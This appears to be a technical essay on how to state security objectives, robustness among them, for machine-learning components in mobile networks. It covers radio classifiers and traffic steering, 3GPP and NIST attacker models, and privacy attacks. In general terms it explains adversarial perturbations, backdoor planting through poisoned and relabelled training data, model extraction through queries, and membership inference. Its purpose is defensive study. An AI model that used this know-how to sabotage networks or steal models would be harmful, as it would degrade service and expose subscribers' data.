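# Security objectives for communication systems that use machine learning, with robustness as one of them

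## Learned components in a communication network

Communication networks, especially mobile ones, now use machine learning to recognise types of signal, forecast how busy a cell will be, and find faults. Engineers used to handle these jobs with formulas and hand-set thresholds. A learned component is a part of the network whose output comes from a model trained on data. Like the rest of the network, it needs security objectives, which are properties that must hold even when an attacker with specified abilities tries to break them. Confidentiality and availability are long-established objectives. Robustness is a newer one, and roughly means that a model stays accurate during an attack.

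A receiver can use a neural network to work out how a distant transmitter encoded its signal. The network takes a short run of measurements and outputs a label, which is usually right. An attacker with a second transmitter nearby can add a weak waveform, usually called a perturbation, computed to push the network towards a wrong label. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, simulated this attack and found that a perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power cut the network's accuracy by half. Random noise of equal power did much less harm.

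That network was small and is now old, but newer designs have the same weakness. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) reports simulated attacks on two learned receivers for 5G. Receivers of this kind perform about as well as conventional ones when nobody interferes. A standard attack did little more damage than random noise, but perturbations of the same power designed around the receiver's decoder raised the share of data blocks lost by one to four orders of magnitude.

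### Where the models sit

A mobile network starts at the device, which may be a phone, a car or a sensor. The radio access network, made up of base stations and their radio links, connects the device to the core network, which keeps track of subscribers and sets up their sessions. A management system configures and maintains all of it. The standards body 3GPP specifies how these parts work together in numbered releases. According to the 3G4G blog post *3GPP Release 19 Description and Summary of Work Items* (April 2026), Release 19 had recently concluded and work was moving on to Release 20 and 6G. Release 19 is therefore the best guide to what the standards currently provide for.

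A typical learned task on the device is positioning, in which a model estimates the device's location from radio measurements. Taksande, Kiran and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* that the positioning model can also run at the base station, in the core's location server or in the core's analytics function. Where the model runs matters for security because it determines who holds the model and whose measurements must be transmitted.

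In the radio access network, the main example is load balancing, which moves traffic away from crowded cells. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the Release 19 description of that network, lists it with energy saving, mobility, network slicing and coverage. For the radio link itself, 3GPP also names steering antenna beams, predicting channel conditions, and positioning.

The core network has a dedicated analytics function, the NWDAF. One of its Release 19 tasks is to predict signalling storms, sudden surges in the control messages that devices and network functions exchange. According to Taksande and colleagues, the NWDAF tracks successful and failed messaging attempts and the load on other functions, identifies the probable source of a surge, and can issue a prediction that is valid for a set period. Other functions then respond according to the operator's policy.

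Management systems use models to find and fix gaps in radio coverage. Here the management function supplies the trained model and the base station runs it, so the model crosses the network. Models can also be sent to phones, and *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, compares two routes for doing so. The operator fully controls the signalling channel, but a large model could crowd out signalling traffic. The ordinary data channel has room for large models, but the operator may be unable to see or control what passes through it.

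3GPP places algorithms and models outside the scope of its standards and specifies the exchange of data around them. A base station may receive predictions from a neighbouring base station as input, but the interfaces between them carry no model-specific performance figures. An operator that wants a guarantee about how a model behaves under attack will have to write it into its own requirements.

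### A modulation classifier and a traffic-steering model

Two learned components will do for most purposes as examples, one working on raw signals and the other on network measurements.

The first learned component is the modulation classifier from the opening case. Modulation is how a transmitter puts bits onto a radio wave. For instance, QPSK shifts the wave's phase among four positions to send two bits at a time, and 16-QAM combines phase and amplitude into sixteen states to send four bits at a time. The receiver records the wave as a series of number pairs, called in-phase and quadrature samples, which together capture amplitude and phase. Sadeghi and Larsson's classifier took 128 such pairs and chose among 11 modulations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 1,024 pairs and 24 modulations in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*.

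In an ordinary 5G link, the base station signals the modulation to the phone, so the phone doesn't need a classifier to identify it. Modulation classifiers are used mainly in spectrum monitoring, where the receiver doesn't have this information. A similar classifier is directly relevant to 5G service in one US band, where 5G systems have to vacate a channel when a radar appears in it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security*, Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2021) study a sensor that detects the radar with a deep neural network. If the sensor is wrong, a base station either stops transmitting unnecessarily or transmits while the radar is using the channel. The modulation classifier is still the better example because researchers have attacked it so often, using public data, that its behaviour under attack is unusually well documented.

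The traffic-steering model performs load balancing, which ETSI describes as spreading load evenly among cells by adjusting handovers, the transfers of a connection from one cell to another. In a simple version, the model uses recent load figures and phones' signal measurements to predict how full each cell will be in a few minutes. If it predicts that cell A will fill up while cell B stays half empty, a rule lowers the threshold at which phones near the boundary switch from A to B. In a study that ended in March 2022, 3GPP had already picked load balancing as one of three main uses of machine learning in radio access. A mistake by the steering model can send many users to the wrong cell at once, unlike a mistake by the classifier, which spoils the reading of a signal.

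Each of these examples does a single job. Most learned components in wireless systems do too, according to Khan, Al Sbeihi and colleagues (2026) in *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks*. They also describe a move towards large shared models that engineers adapt to several tasks. If that move succeeds, a flaw in one shared model could presumably affect many tasks.

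### Training, inference and accuracy

A model acquires its parameters during training. Usually, engineers collect examples labeled with the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce a measure of error across those examples. Inference is the use of the trained model on new input. The NWDAF has separate logical functions for training models and running them, though an operator may deploy both together.

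A classifier, such as the modulation classifier, outputs one of a fixed set of labels. A regression model, such as the load predictor inside the traffic-steering model, outputs a number on a continuous scale.

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, which engineers measure on examples they kept out of training. Sadeghi and Larsson used half of their 220,000 example signals for training and half for testing. Guessing blindly among 11 equally common modulations scores about 9 percent, so the natural baseline for a failing classifier is 9 percent rather than zero. A regression model is almost never exactly right, so its accuracy means little without a tolerance, such as counting a load forecast as correct if it is within five percentage points of the true load.

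Accuracy also depends on the noise level and on whether the classifier is under attack. Signals in that dataset range from a hundred times weaker than the background noise to about sixty times stronger, and no classifier does equally well on all of them. Liu and colleagues tested only on signals ten times stronger than the noise, and they reported accuracy without an attack (clean accuracy) separately from accuracy under attack. An accuracy figure reported without the noise level and the attack is close to useless for security purposes.

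### Two times to attack, and what the attacker knows

Most attacks on learned components are of two types, distinguished by when they happen. An evasion attack, such as the one using the weak second transmitter, changes the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output. ETSI warns that an attacker who perturbs the input measurements of a traffic-steering model could trigger handovers to worse cells and degrade service in places the attacker chooses.

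A poisoning attack comes earlier and changes the training data or the model updates so that the finished model misbehaves. ETSI's example is a load-balancing model that, after poisoning, overloads particular cells whenever a certain trigger appears in its input. Specialists call this a backdoor. Sagduyu and colleagues explain that an attacker plants one by adding the trigger to a few training examples and changing their labels to the desired wrong answer, then later presents the same trigger to the finished model. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) applies the idea to modulation classifiers. The attacker wants the model to handle inputs without the trigger correctly, so an engineer who checks only accuracy on clean inputs may miss the backdoor.

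The attacker's knowledge also matters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know the architecture but not the parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but engineers test against white-box attacks to assess the worst case.

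To attack a modulation classifier without full knowledge of it, Sadeghi and Larsson built a substitute network with a different architecture. They computed a single perturbation on the substitute, designed to work across inputs, and applied it to the target with random shifts in time. It did about as much damage as a perturbation computed with full knowledge of the target. The test covered only one classifier in simulation, but the result is evidence against relying on a model's secrecy as the main defence.

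### Measuring the disturbance in decibels

Radio engineers compare two powers in decibels (dB), defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. At 0 dB the powers are equal, at 10 dB the first is ten times the second, and at −20 dB it is one hundredth of the second. Decibels are convenient largely because adding them multiplies the underlying ratios.

The quantity that matters most for evasion attacks on radio signals is the perturbation-to-signal ratio, or PSR. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) gives it as

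PSR = 10 log₁₀(P_δ / P_S),

where P_δ is the power of the perturbation and P_S that of the legitimate signal. In that work the perturbation comes from the legitimate transmitter, which alters its own signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier fails. The arithmetic is the same whoever sends it. A stated PSR often serves as the attack budget, the largest disturbance that the attacker is assumed able to make.

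Receivers also produce noise, and a perturbation weaker than that noise is hard to notice. The perturbation's strength relative to the noise, in decibels, is the PSR plus the signal-to-noise ratio. If the signal is 10 dB above the noise and the PSR is −20 dB, the perturbation is 10 dB below the noise, which means it has a tenth of the noise's power. Sadeghi and Larsson found that white-box perturbations computed separately for each signal could make the classifier mislabel every signal once they were about as strong as the noise, and that much weaker ones still reduced its accuracy considerably.

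### Why radio differs from ordinary computing

To change the data that someone else's program receives, an attacker on an ordinary computer system usually has to get into something: an account, a server, a cable. A radio receiver has no comparable barrier at its antenna, which picks up the sum of everything transmitted in its band. In simplified notation, the set-up of Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, comes to

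r = h₁x + h₂δ + n.

The receiver gets r = h₁x + h₂δ + n, where x is the legitimate signal, δ is the perturbation, and n is noise. The factors h₁ and h₂ represent the weakening and phase shift of x and δ along their separate paths through the air. Anyone in range with a transmitter can add the term h₂δ. Encryption does not prevent this, because the classifier works on raw samples, before the receiver has any bits to decrypt or check.

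An attacker can easily add energy to the classifier's input, but controlling what arrives is harder because the channel turns the transmitted perturbation δ into h₂δ. Kim and colleagues found that perturbations designed without regard to h₂ failed to mislead the classifier, while those that took it into account cut accuracy significantly. A perturbation designed for the path to one receiver also failed on another, unless the attacker designed it for both. Sagduyu and colleagues add that a radio attacker normally cannot observe the target's exact input or its output labels, and has to infer the model's decisions from the network's behavior on air. A black-box attacker in radio may therefore have less information than one who can query an online service.

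Sadeghi and Larsson added the perturbation directly to the receiver's input, which is the best case for the attacker. Saini and colleagues did the same, and say their results show a weakness in the receiver model, but not that someone could carry out the attack over the air. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) tests a system whose transmitter and receiver are trained together as one network, with a perturbation sent at −6 dB, about a quarter of the signal's power. In simulation, the attack still raised the block error rate under fading, timing errors and extra path loss. Such conditions can weaken the perturbation before it reaches the victim, so an attack budget stated at the attacker's transmitter is not equivalent to the same number stated at the victim's antenna.

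The traffic-steering model is less exposed because its inputs arrive as messages inside the network, not as raw radio energy. However, some of those messages are measurement results from users' devices, which 3GPP lists among the inputs for machine learning in the radio access network. An attacker who owns a phone with a valid subscription could therefore send the model false measurements through the normal reporting channel.

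## Stating a security objective from the attacker's side

A usable security requirement specifies something that a particular kind of attacker must be unable to do. For example, an operator might worry that phones will send false measurements to its traffic-steering model. If it required only that "the model shall be secure", nobody could test the requirement, and a supplier could claim to meet it with almost any product. To write a usable requirement, the operator has to separate the objective from three things that people often confuse with it: threats (ways an attacker might defeat the objective), vulnerabilities (weaknesses that let a threat succeed) and mechanisms (what engineers build to stop threats).

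Subscriber tracking in 5G shows why the separation matters. 5G hides each subscriber's permanent identifier, but *A cheap fake base station can still track 5G subscribers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that commercial networks assign temporary identifiers that are predictable enough to make tracking possible. The objective is that an outsider cannot track a subscriber. The threat is someone with a fake base station, the vulnerability is the predictable temporary identifier, and the mechanism is the hiding of the permanent one. The objective fails even though the mechanism is in place, so an operator whose requirement was "hide the permanent identifier" could meet it while outsiders tracked its subscribers.

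Some standards documents already treat these separately. The threat model from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that specifies open interfaces for radio access networks, has separate clauses for critical assets, threat agents, vulnerabilities and threats, and includes threats against machine learning. ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) describes how threats, threat agents and assets relate, and covers AI as both a target and a threat agent.

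### The four parts of a usable objective

A testable objective has four parts. The asset is whatever the operator wants to protect, such as the model's parameters or the service in a cell. The attacker model sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. The forbidden event is what must not happen to the asset, and the tolerance is how often it may happen anyway, or how much loss the operator will accept. In symbols:

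P(E | a) ≤ p for every attacker a in A,

where A is the set of attackers who fit the attacker model, E is the forbidden event, and p is the tolerated probability over a stated period. Where harm comes in degrees, a limit on the expected loss, such as the number of dropped calls, can replace p.

The condition covers every attacker in A, so whether the objective holds depends on the most effective one. One failed attack in a test is therefore weak evidence that the objective holds, since a better-designed attack may succeed, as one did against Saini and colleagues' learned receivers. For the same reason, adding attackers to A can never make an objective easier to meet.

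The objective "The model shall be secure" has none of the four parts. The asset could be the parameters, the training data or the forecasts, and the attacker could be anyone from a subscriber to the firm that trained the model. A usable replacement might read, "Someone who controls up to 20 subscribed phones, and who knows the model's design but not its parameters, must not be able to keep any cell overloaded for more than ten minutes a month by sending false measurements." This version is specific enough for an engineer to dispute each number and for a tester to try to violate the objective.

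Existing standards often supply only some of these parts. *Security requirements and features*, a clause of 3GPP's 5G security standard, requires the system to be able to prevent bidding-down attacks, in which an attacker makes a phone and the network each believe that the other lacks a security feature that both have. The clause describes the forbidden event precisely but specifies neither the attacker's resources nor a tolerated failure rate. These omissions probably do little harm in a cryptographic protocol, because designers usually assume that the attacker controls the channel and aim to make the attacker's chance of success negligible.

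A learned component makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it. *Machine Learning Threatens 5G Security* (Suomalainen, Juhola and colleagues, 2020) points out that its predictions are statistical, and that for many learning algorithms the error on new data is unknown. The forbidden event can also have ordinary causes, such as a football match that overloads a cell. The operator therefore has to measure how often the event happens without an attack before it can say how much more often an attacker may cause it. The operator can't derive this number from theory. NIST notes that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that engineers tend to adopt defences because they appear to work in practice.

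The attacker model can use NIST's terms to describe the attacker's access. An attacker may control the training data, the model itself, the inputs to the finished model or the source code, or may only be able to submit queries. NIST also distinguishes attackers who can choose the labels on poisoned training examples from those who cannot. An operator can use these distinctions to work out which threats remain. A backdoor attack, for instance, normally requires control of both the training data and the later inputs, but NIST lists source code as another way to plant a backdoor, particularly when an outside firm does the training. An operator that can rule out control of the source code, and of either the training data or the inputs, might therefore leave backdoors off its list.

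### The eight dimensions of X.805

In 2003, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published Recommendation X.805, a standard checklist of eight security properties that it calls security dimensions. Seven of them correspond to objectives for learned components, though one goes by a different name.

| X.805 dimension | What it provides | Matching objective |
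|---|---|---|
| Access control | Protection against unauthorised use of network resources | Authorisation |
| Authentication | Confirmation of who is communicating | Authentication |
| Non-repudiation | Ways to stop someone denying that they caused an event | Non-repudiation |
| Data confidentiality | Protection of data from unauthorised disclosure | Confidentiality |
| Communication security | Assurance that information flows only between authorised endpoints | No separate entry |
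| Data integrity | Protection of the correctness and accuracy of data | Integrity |
| Availability | Prevention of denial of authorised access | Availability |
| Privacy | Protection of what an observer could infer from network activity | Privacy |

The ITU document also divides a network into three layers (infrastructure, services and applications) and three planes (management, control and end-user). Applying the eight dimensions to each of the nine combinations of layer and plane gives 72 cases to consider. Working through them is tedious but useful. For example, handover commands from the steering model belong to the control plane, while the delivery of a new model version belongs to the management plane. An operator that worries only about phones that send false data could easily forget to protect that delivery.

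X.805 works better as a checklist than as a set of objectives. ITU describes its security dimensions as measures, and defines authentication and non-repudiation as methods, which makes them closer to mechanisms. The short definitions, such as the one for "availability", identify what an operator should protect but don't specify an attacker or how much failure is acceptable.

Dropping communication security as a separate entry loses little. Suppose an attacker tricks the steering model into moving phones to a cell where the attacker can watch the traffic. If the attacker reads the traffic, confidentiality has failed. If the attacker learns only who was there, privacy has failed, and if the traffic never arrives, availability has failed. The exception is an operator with a duty about the route itself, such as a promise to keep traffic inside one country, which would have to list diversion as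 a forbidden event.

Safety, meaning freedom from harm to people and property, is missing from X.805 and has to be added. Suomalainen and colleagues warn that if machine learning controls the movement of drones and satellites that carry network equipment, an attack on the network's availability could make them crash and endanger people.

### Lists written as attacker goals

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to list security objectives as attacker goals. ETSI's telecom report adopts four such goals and attributes them to NIST. An availability breakdown degrades a deployed model's performance. An integrity violation produces incorrect results through evasion or poisoning, and a privacy compromise reveals something about the training data or the model. The report defines the fourth goal, abuse violation, almost circularly as the abuse of a deployed model to achieve the attacker's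 goals.

The current NIST text, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), no longer matches that list. It has only three goals for predictive models, which classify or forecast, and covers misuse under generative AI. ETSI's "abuse" probably comes from an earlier edition, since the law firm Baker Botts lists abuse as one of four major types of attack in its summary of that edition. The loss of the fourth goal hardly matters for a modulation classifier or a traffic-steering model, because an outsider has few ways to misuse a model that produces a label or a load forecast.

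The two texts also define availability differently, and this difference matters more. NIST defines an availability breakdown as interference with other users' timely and reliable access to a system's services. If poisoning makes the steering model's forecasts worse everywhere but they still arrive on time, this is an availability breakdown under ETSI's definition. Under NIST's, it depends on what "reliable" covers, although NIST does count some poisoning attacks under availability. An energy-latency attack, in which queries make a model slow or use more power, easily fits NIST's definition but fits ETSI's only if slowness counts as poor performance. ETSI's threat ontology puts violations of integrity and availability under a single heading. A contract should spell out the forbidden event, because the two sides could interpret "availability" differently.

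The term "privacy" also needs care because NIST uses it both for leaks of personal data from the training set and for the theft of a model's weights, which is a breach of confidentiality in traditional security. NIST says it follows the machine-learning field's usage.

Suomalainen and colleagues had already drawn up a list specific to 5G in 2020, when researchers were still working out many of the uses they examined. It has five threats:

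- denial of service, where misconfiguration, congestion or overload makes network services unavailable
- denial of detection, where a model fails to signal an event, an attack or a fault
- unfair use of resources, where the attacker gets better service than others or makes victims carry extra load or use extra energy
- leaks of company secrets, whether from the data or from the model
- leaks of customers' personal data.

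Two of these are easy to miss with X.805. Denial of detection is a wrong output whose main harm comes later, when an intruder exploits the missed detection. In unfair use, an attacker gets the network to route nobody else onto an uncongested slice (a portion of the network set aside for certain traffic). The attacker may be a paying subscriber who is entitled to use that slice, in which case access control, as ITU defines it, has not failed.

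The list also leaves out spoofing, tampering, repudiation and elevation of privilege, which are four of the six categories in STRIDE, a widely used threat checklist. The other two are information disclosure and denial of service. Suomalainen and colleagues regard the four as ways of carrying out their five threats. They focus on weaknesses peculiar to machine learning, such as indirect tampering, where this reasoning is easy to follow. A subscriber who sends false measurements makes the steering model send traffic to the wrong place without ever touching the model. The harm is the congestion, whether the attacker causes it by lying, breaking into a server or impersonating a base station. Similarly, repudiation lets the attacker deny the false reports and so helps them try again, but it does not itself cause congestion.

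This seems right about what attackers want, but authentication, authorisation and non-repudiation should remain objectives. Objectives like these, which concern an attacker's means, are often easier to enforce than those about an attacker's ends, although meeting them is not enough. For example, a network can check the signature on a message before acting on it, but may detect congestion only after customers have been affected.

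### 3GPP's draft attacker model for 6G

3GPP's security group has started to describe the attacker it assumes for 6G. Ericsson and NTT DOCOMO's *Proposal for an Attacker model Threat and Risk Analysis Annex* (October 2025) called for an explicit attacker model in an annex to the group's 6G security study. The annex would also model the system, including its data flows and its trust boundaries, which are the points where data passes between parts that do not fully trust each other.

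Version 0.3.0 of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (February 2026) defines an attacker model as a description of the attacker's location and capabilities, such as what the attacker can access. The clause reserved for describing the attackers is still empty. Including location makes sense for radio, but the definition omits the attacker's goal and knowledge. Knowledge can decide the outcome of an attack on a learned component, as the attacker's knowledge of the channel did in Kim and colleagues' study.

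The annex may not have much influence either. An early draft of Nokia's *Attacker Model update* (2026) called it "a consistent reference" for understanding the attacker model. In Nokia's later draft, whose wording went into the study, the annex only offers preliminary understanding while the group develops its list of key issues, and the solutions and conclusions do not cite it. Each key issue is supposed to list its own threats, so the study should still cover attackers, but two solutions could reach the conclusions having assumed quite different attackers.

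A second annex contains a worked risk analysis, which represents the views of individual companies and not a consensus. It covers short control messages at the medium access control (MAC) layer, which sits below the layer where 5G secures traffic between phone and base station. The method takes its threat types from STRIDE. Of the ten groups of messages analysed, nine have denial of service as their threat type and the tenth has leaks of position. None has spoofing, tampering or repudiation as its threat type, and tampering or manipulation appears mostly as a means of causing denial of service or leaks. Suomalainen and colleagues divided ends from means in a similar way.

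### The traffic-steering model, objective by objective

The table below lists the steering model's objectives in the four-part form, including a rough version of robustness. The figures are illustrative. A real operator would base its figures on its own traffic, contracts and legal duties.

| Objective | Asset | Attacker | Forbidden event | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The model's parameters | A business customer who can query the model | Builds a copy that gives nearly the same forecasts | 1 percent chance within 100,000 queries |
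| Privacy | Subscribers' movements | An analyst who sees only the forecasts | Works out whether a given person was in cell A at a given hour | Right in at most 52 percent of cases, where guessing gives 50 |
| Integrity | Load reports between base stations | Someone who can tap and alter the link | Alters a report without the receiver noticing | 1 in a billion altered reports |
| Availability | Service in the steered cells | The owner of 20 subscribed phones | Overloads a cell by sending false measurements | 10 minutes per cell per month |
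| Authentication | The identity behind each report | Someone with a fake base station and no valid keys | Passes off a report as a real base station's | 1 in a billion attempts |
| Authorisation | Handover thresholds | An employee with a login for a different system | Changes a threshold | No cases |
| Non-repudiation | The record of model releases | An engineer who released a faulty model | Plausibly denies having released it | No cases |
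| Safety | Emergency calls | The owner of 20 subscribed phones | Makes a call fail by having the model steer it to a full cell | 1 call in a million |
| Robustness | Accuracy of the load forecasts | The owner of 20 subscribed phones, who also knows the model's design | Lowers the share of forecasts within five points of the true load | From 95 percent to no less than 90 |

The owner of 20 phones appears in three rows but not in the authentication row, because the phones are genuine and their identities are correct. The operator could therefore meet its authentication objective perfectly and still miss its objectives for availability, safety and robustness. A tolerance of "no cases" is reasonable for a rule that ordinary software enforces, such as who may change a threshold, but unreasonable for a forecast.

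Suomalainen and colleagues' analysis of load balancing between data centres gives a way to check the table for gaps. In one of their scenarios, all the load goes to a single target while other resources stand idle. This fits the availability row if cells replace data centres. In another, someone consumes a resource unfairly, which fits none of the rows. For example, a subscriber who fooled the model into keeping cell B nearly empty for private use might not overload anything or break any access rule. An operator that wants to prevent this needs to add a tenth row to the table.

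### Too few attackers, or too many

Everything in the four-part form depends on A, the set of attackers. If A is too small, the objective does not cover every attacker the system actually faces. Designers often leave out the insider. *Хакер перехватывает ваш трафик — и это только начало* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on 84 vulnerabilities in 5G networks, describes a class of flaws in open mobile-network software that stem from excessive trust between components. Presumably the designers did not consider that one network component might attack another.

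Attacker models also go out of date. NIST's *New NCCoE 5G Cybersecurity White Paper Available* (2026) warns that inexpensive, off-the-shelf hardware and software now let attackers imitate a carrier's equipment, which may once have seemed possible only for governments. Skilled attacks are also becoming easier to automate. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models autonomously compromised a hardened, simulated company network in which the UK AI Security Institute had planted no attack path. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The test was not on a mobile network, but an attacker model that assumes skilled people are scarce now looks unsafe.

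It helps to define attackers by what they can do rather than who they are. "Anyone who can send measurement reports from 20 phones" covers criminals, rivals, pranksters and AI agents without listing them. Checking what someone on the far side of each trust boundary could send, as the Ericsson and NTT DOCOMO proposal would allow, should identify many of the insiders. The operator can also date the attacker model and review it when prices or tools change. These steps don't guarantee a complete list, but unlike "the model shall be secure", they put the assumption about attackers in writing, where a reviewer can object to it.

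The opposite mistake is to make A so large that no objective can hold. An attacker with unlimited transmit power can drown out any receiver, and one who controls all the training data can teach the model anything. If A includes such attackers, the probability of the forbidden event approaches one whatever the engineers do. Even moderate attackers may force trade-offs. Vassilev, a NIST researcher, argued in a presentation that no system can maximise both accuracy and robustness to attack, so organisations must prioritise. Nokia, a vendor, says eliminating all risks is impossible and recommends ranking them and dealing with the major ones.

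Ranking is sound advice, but it does not set a limit for a particular attacker. A more precise approach is to assume white-box knowledge, since operators can rarely be sure what an attacker has learned, and to set realistic limits on resources. Transmit power, subscribed phones and physical presence near a receiver all require money or effort, and an operator can estimate how much. The "worst case" is then the worst that someone can do within a stated attack budget, and an objective can still be met in that case.

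Under 3GPP's MAC-layer annex, 3GPP will not address an attack at the MAC layer if its risk is no worse than that of an attack nobody can fully prevent, such as radio jamming. The draft's factors for judging whether two attacks are equivalent include where the attacker has to be, whether the attacker has to stay active for the effect to last, and whether the attacks need similar conditions to work. The rule is practical because blocking one attack achieves little if an equivalent one remains possible. However, it could exclude too many attacks if applied unchanged to the modulation classifier. An attacker who sends perturbations may have to be as close as a jammer and transmit for as long, but can do the same damage with less power and less risk of being noticed. An operator that uses the rule for learned components should also compare the power needed and the chance of detection.

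## Confidentiality and privacy

Confidentiality means that unauthorised parties do not learn protected information. Privacy means that data about people does not expose them. A thief who copies a database of subscribers' movements breaches both, but either can be breached without the other.

Confidentiality and privacy can fail independently. If a rival steals the parameters of a modulation classifier trained entirely on computer-generated signals, confidentiality has failed because the owner has lost something that cost money to make. Privacy is intact, since no personal data went into the model. Now suppose an operator lets an analyst work with the steering model's measurement reports, and the analyst infers from them that a certain subscriber spends every Thursday night away from home. The subscriber's privacy has failed, even though confidentiality has held because the analyst had permission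 to see every report.

In *SoK*, an early survey of machine-learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) defined confidentiality in terms of both the model and its training data. They noted that an attack on the training data can also harm the privacy of whoever the data came from. NIST similarly notes in a footnote that the loss of information about a model may also count as a privacy event if it harms individuals, for example through identity theft.

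An operator's attacker model depends on whether the objective is confidentiality or privacy. An attacker on confidentiality lacks permission, while an attacker on privacy may have every permission the operator grants. The operator therefore has to define a privacy violation as an inference about a person, not just access to a file.

### What becomes secret

A learned component adds four things to the operator's list of possible secrets.

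- **Training data.** The steering model might learn from months of measurement reports, which together trace where thousands of phones went.
- **Parameters.** These can be valuable intellectual property, and they also carry traces of the training data.
- **Queries.** A query to a positioning model contains one phone's radio measurements, which are about as revealing as the location that the model returns.
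- **Outputs.** A load forecast for a cell beside a factory could tell a competitor when the factory plans to run extra shifts.

Access control and encrypted storage can protect the files that hold all four. However, a model's outputs depend on its parameters, which depend on its training data, so someone who is allowed to see only the outputs can try to infer the parameters or training data from them.

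### Extraction, inversion and membership inference

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Empowered Communication Systems and Networks*, describe three ways of working backwards.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Answers to queries that the attacker chooses | A copy that behaves much like the original |
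| Model inversion | The trained model and some background information | A reconstruction of training data, or some of its properties |
| Membership inference | The model's response to a particular record | Whether that record was in the training data |

A business customer could extract a load-forecasting model by submitting many load histories, saving the forecasts and training a second model on the pairs. A thief needs only a copy that is nearly right on realistic inputs, so extraction remains a threat despite research, cited by NIST, showing that an exact copy is impossible and a functionally equivalent one is NP-hard to obtain. NP-hard here means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Some attackers can also avoid queries, since researchers have recovered simple neural networks from a device's electromagnetic emissions. Operators can limit queries or look for suspicious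 ones, but NIST warns that determined, well-resourced attackers can get round both defences. A stolen copy also helps attackers with later evasion attacks.

Inverting a classifier typically produces a representative example of a class, so the harm depends on what the classes are. A representative 16-QAM signal reveals only textbook information. But if the classifier recognises individual transmitters, each class is one device, such as a person's phone, and the example describes that device. Stronger attacks recover actual training records. NIST describes one that recovers them from the parameters of certain neural networks, and another that recovers a record when the attacker already knows all the others.

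Membership inference exploits a model's tendency to make smaller errors on its training examples than on new ones. A simple attack guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's error on it falls below a threshold, such as the average training error. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) lists other signals that attackers have used, including the model's confidence, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and, for white-box attackers, its internal gradients. Some attacks need only the predicted label, so hiding the model's confidence scores makes membership inference harder but does not prevent it.

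Membership in a training set can reveal a lot when the set is selective. If an operator trained a model only on data from phones that were at a political rally, anyone who learned that a phone's data was in the training set would also learn that the phone was at the rally.

### A guessing game for membership

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned membership inference into a game with three steps:

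1. A challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or draw a fresh one from the same population.
3. The attacker gets the record and access to the model, and guesses which kind of record it is.

Someone who guesses blindly is right half the time. The attacker's advantage rescales success so that blind guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1:

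advantage = 2 × P(correct guess) − 1 = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members. Because member and non-member records come from the same population, only the model can give the attacker an advantage.

Suppose the challenger plays 2,000 rounds, half of them with members. The attacker says "member" for 600 of the 1,000 members and 200 of the 1,000 non-members. The true-positive rate is 0.6 and the false-positive rate is 0.2, so the advantage is 0.4. The attacker is right in 1,400 rounds, an accuracy of 0.7, and 2 × 0.7 − 1 also gives 0.4.

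A more cautious attacker might say "member" for only 410 members and 10 non-members. The advantage is again 0.4, but this attacker is far more dangerous to the people it identifies, because about 98 percent of its "member" answers are correct, compared with 75 percent of the first attacker's. The difference matters even more outside the game, where members are usually rare. If only one person in a hundred is a member, the first attacker's "member" answers are correct about 3 percent of the time and the cautious attacker's about 29 percent. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) concludes that advantage alone is not a reliable measure of leakage. A privacy requirement should therefore also limit the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1 percent.

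Yeom and colleagues also found that overfitting, which is when a model does much better on its training data than on new data, is enough to make membership inference possible but is not necessary. A malicious training algorithm could produce a model that reveals exactly which records it was trained on while losing very little accuracy on new data. An operator that buys a model from an outside firm therefore can't treat good accuracy on new data as proof of privacy.

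### A measurement on network traffic

Traffic recordings are sensitive, so researchers sometimes train a generative model on them and share its synthetic output instead. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much information about the original recordings this output leaks. The study used four generators of different designs and five datasets, each with between 480 and 1,103 recordings. Its attacks had access only to the generators' output. To limit memorisation, the researchers trained three of the four generators for only one pass over the data.

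On the most exposed combination of generator and dataset, the membership attack reached a true-positive rate of 0.88 with a false-positive rate of at most 0.01. Some other combinations revealed almost nothing about membership. The high figure needs some caution because, unlike in the game above, the non-members were recordings of types of traffic that were entirely absent from training. The attack may therefore partly have detected unfamiliar types of traffic rather than individual recordings.

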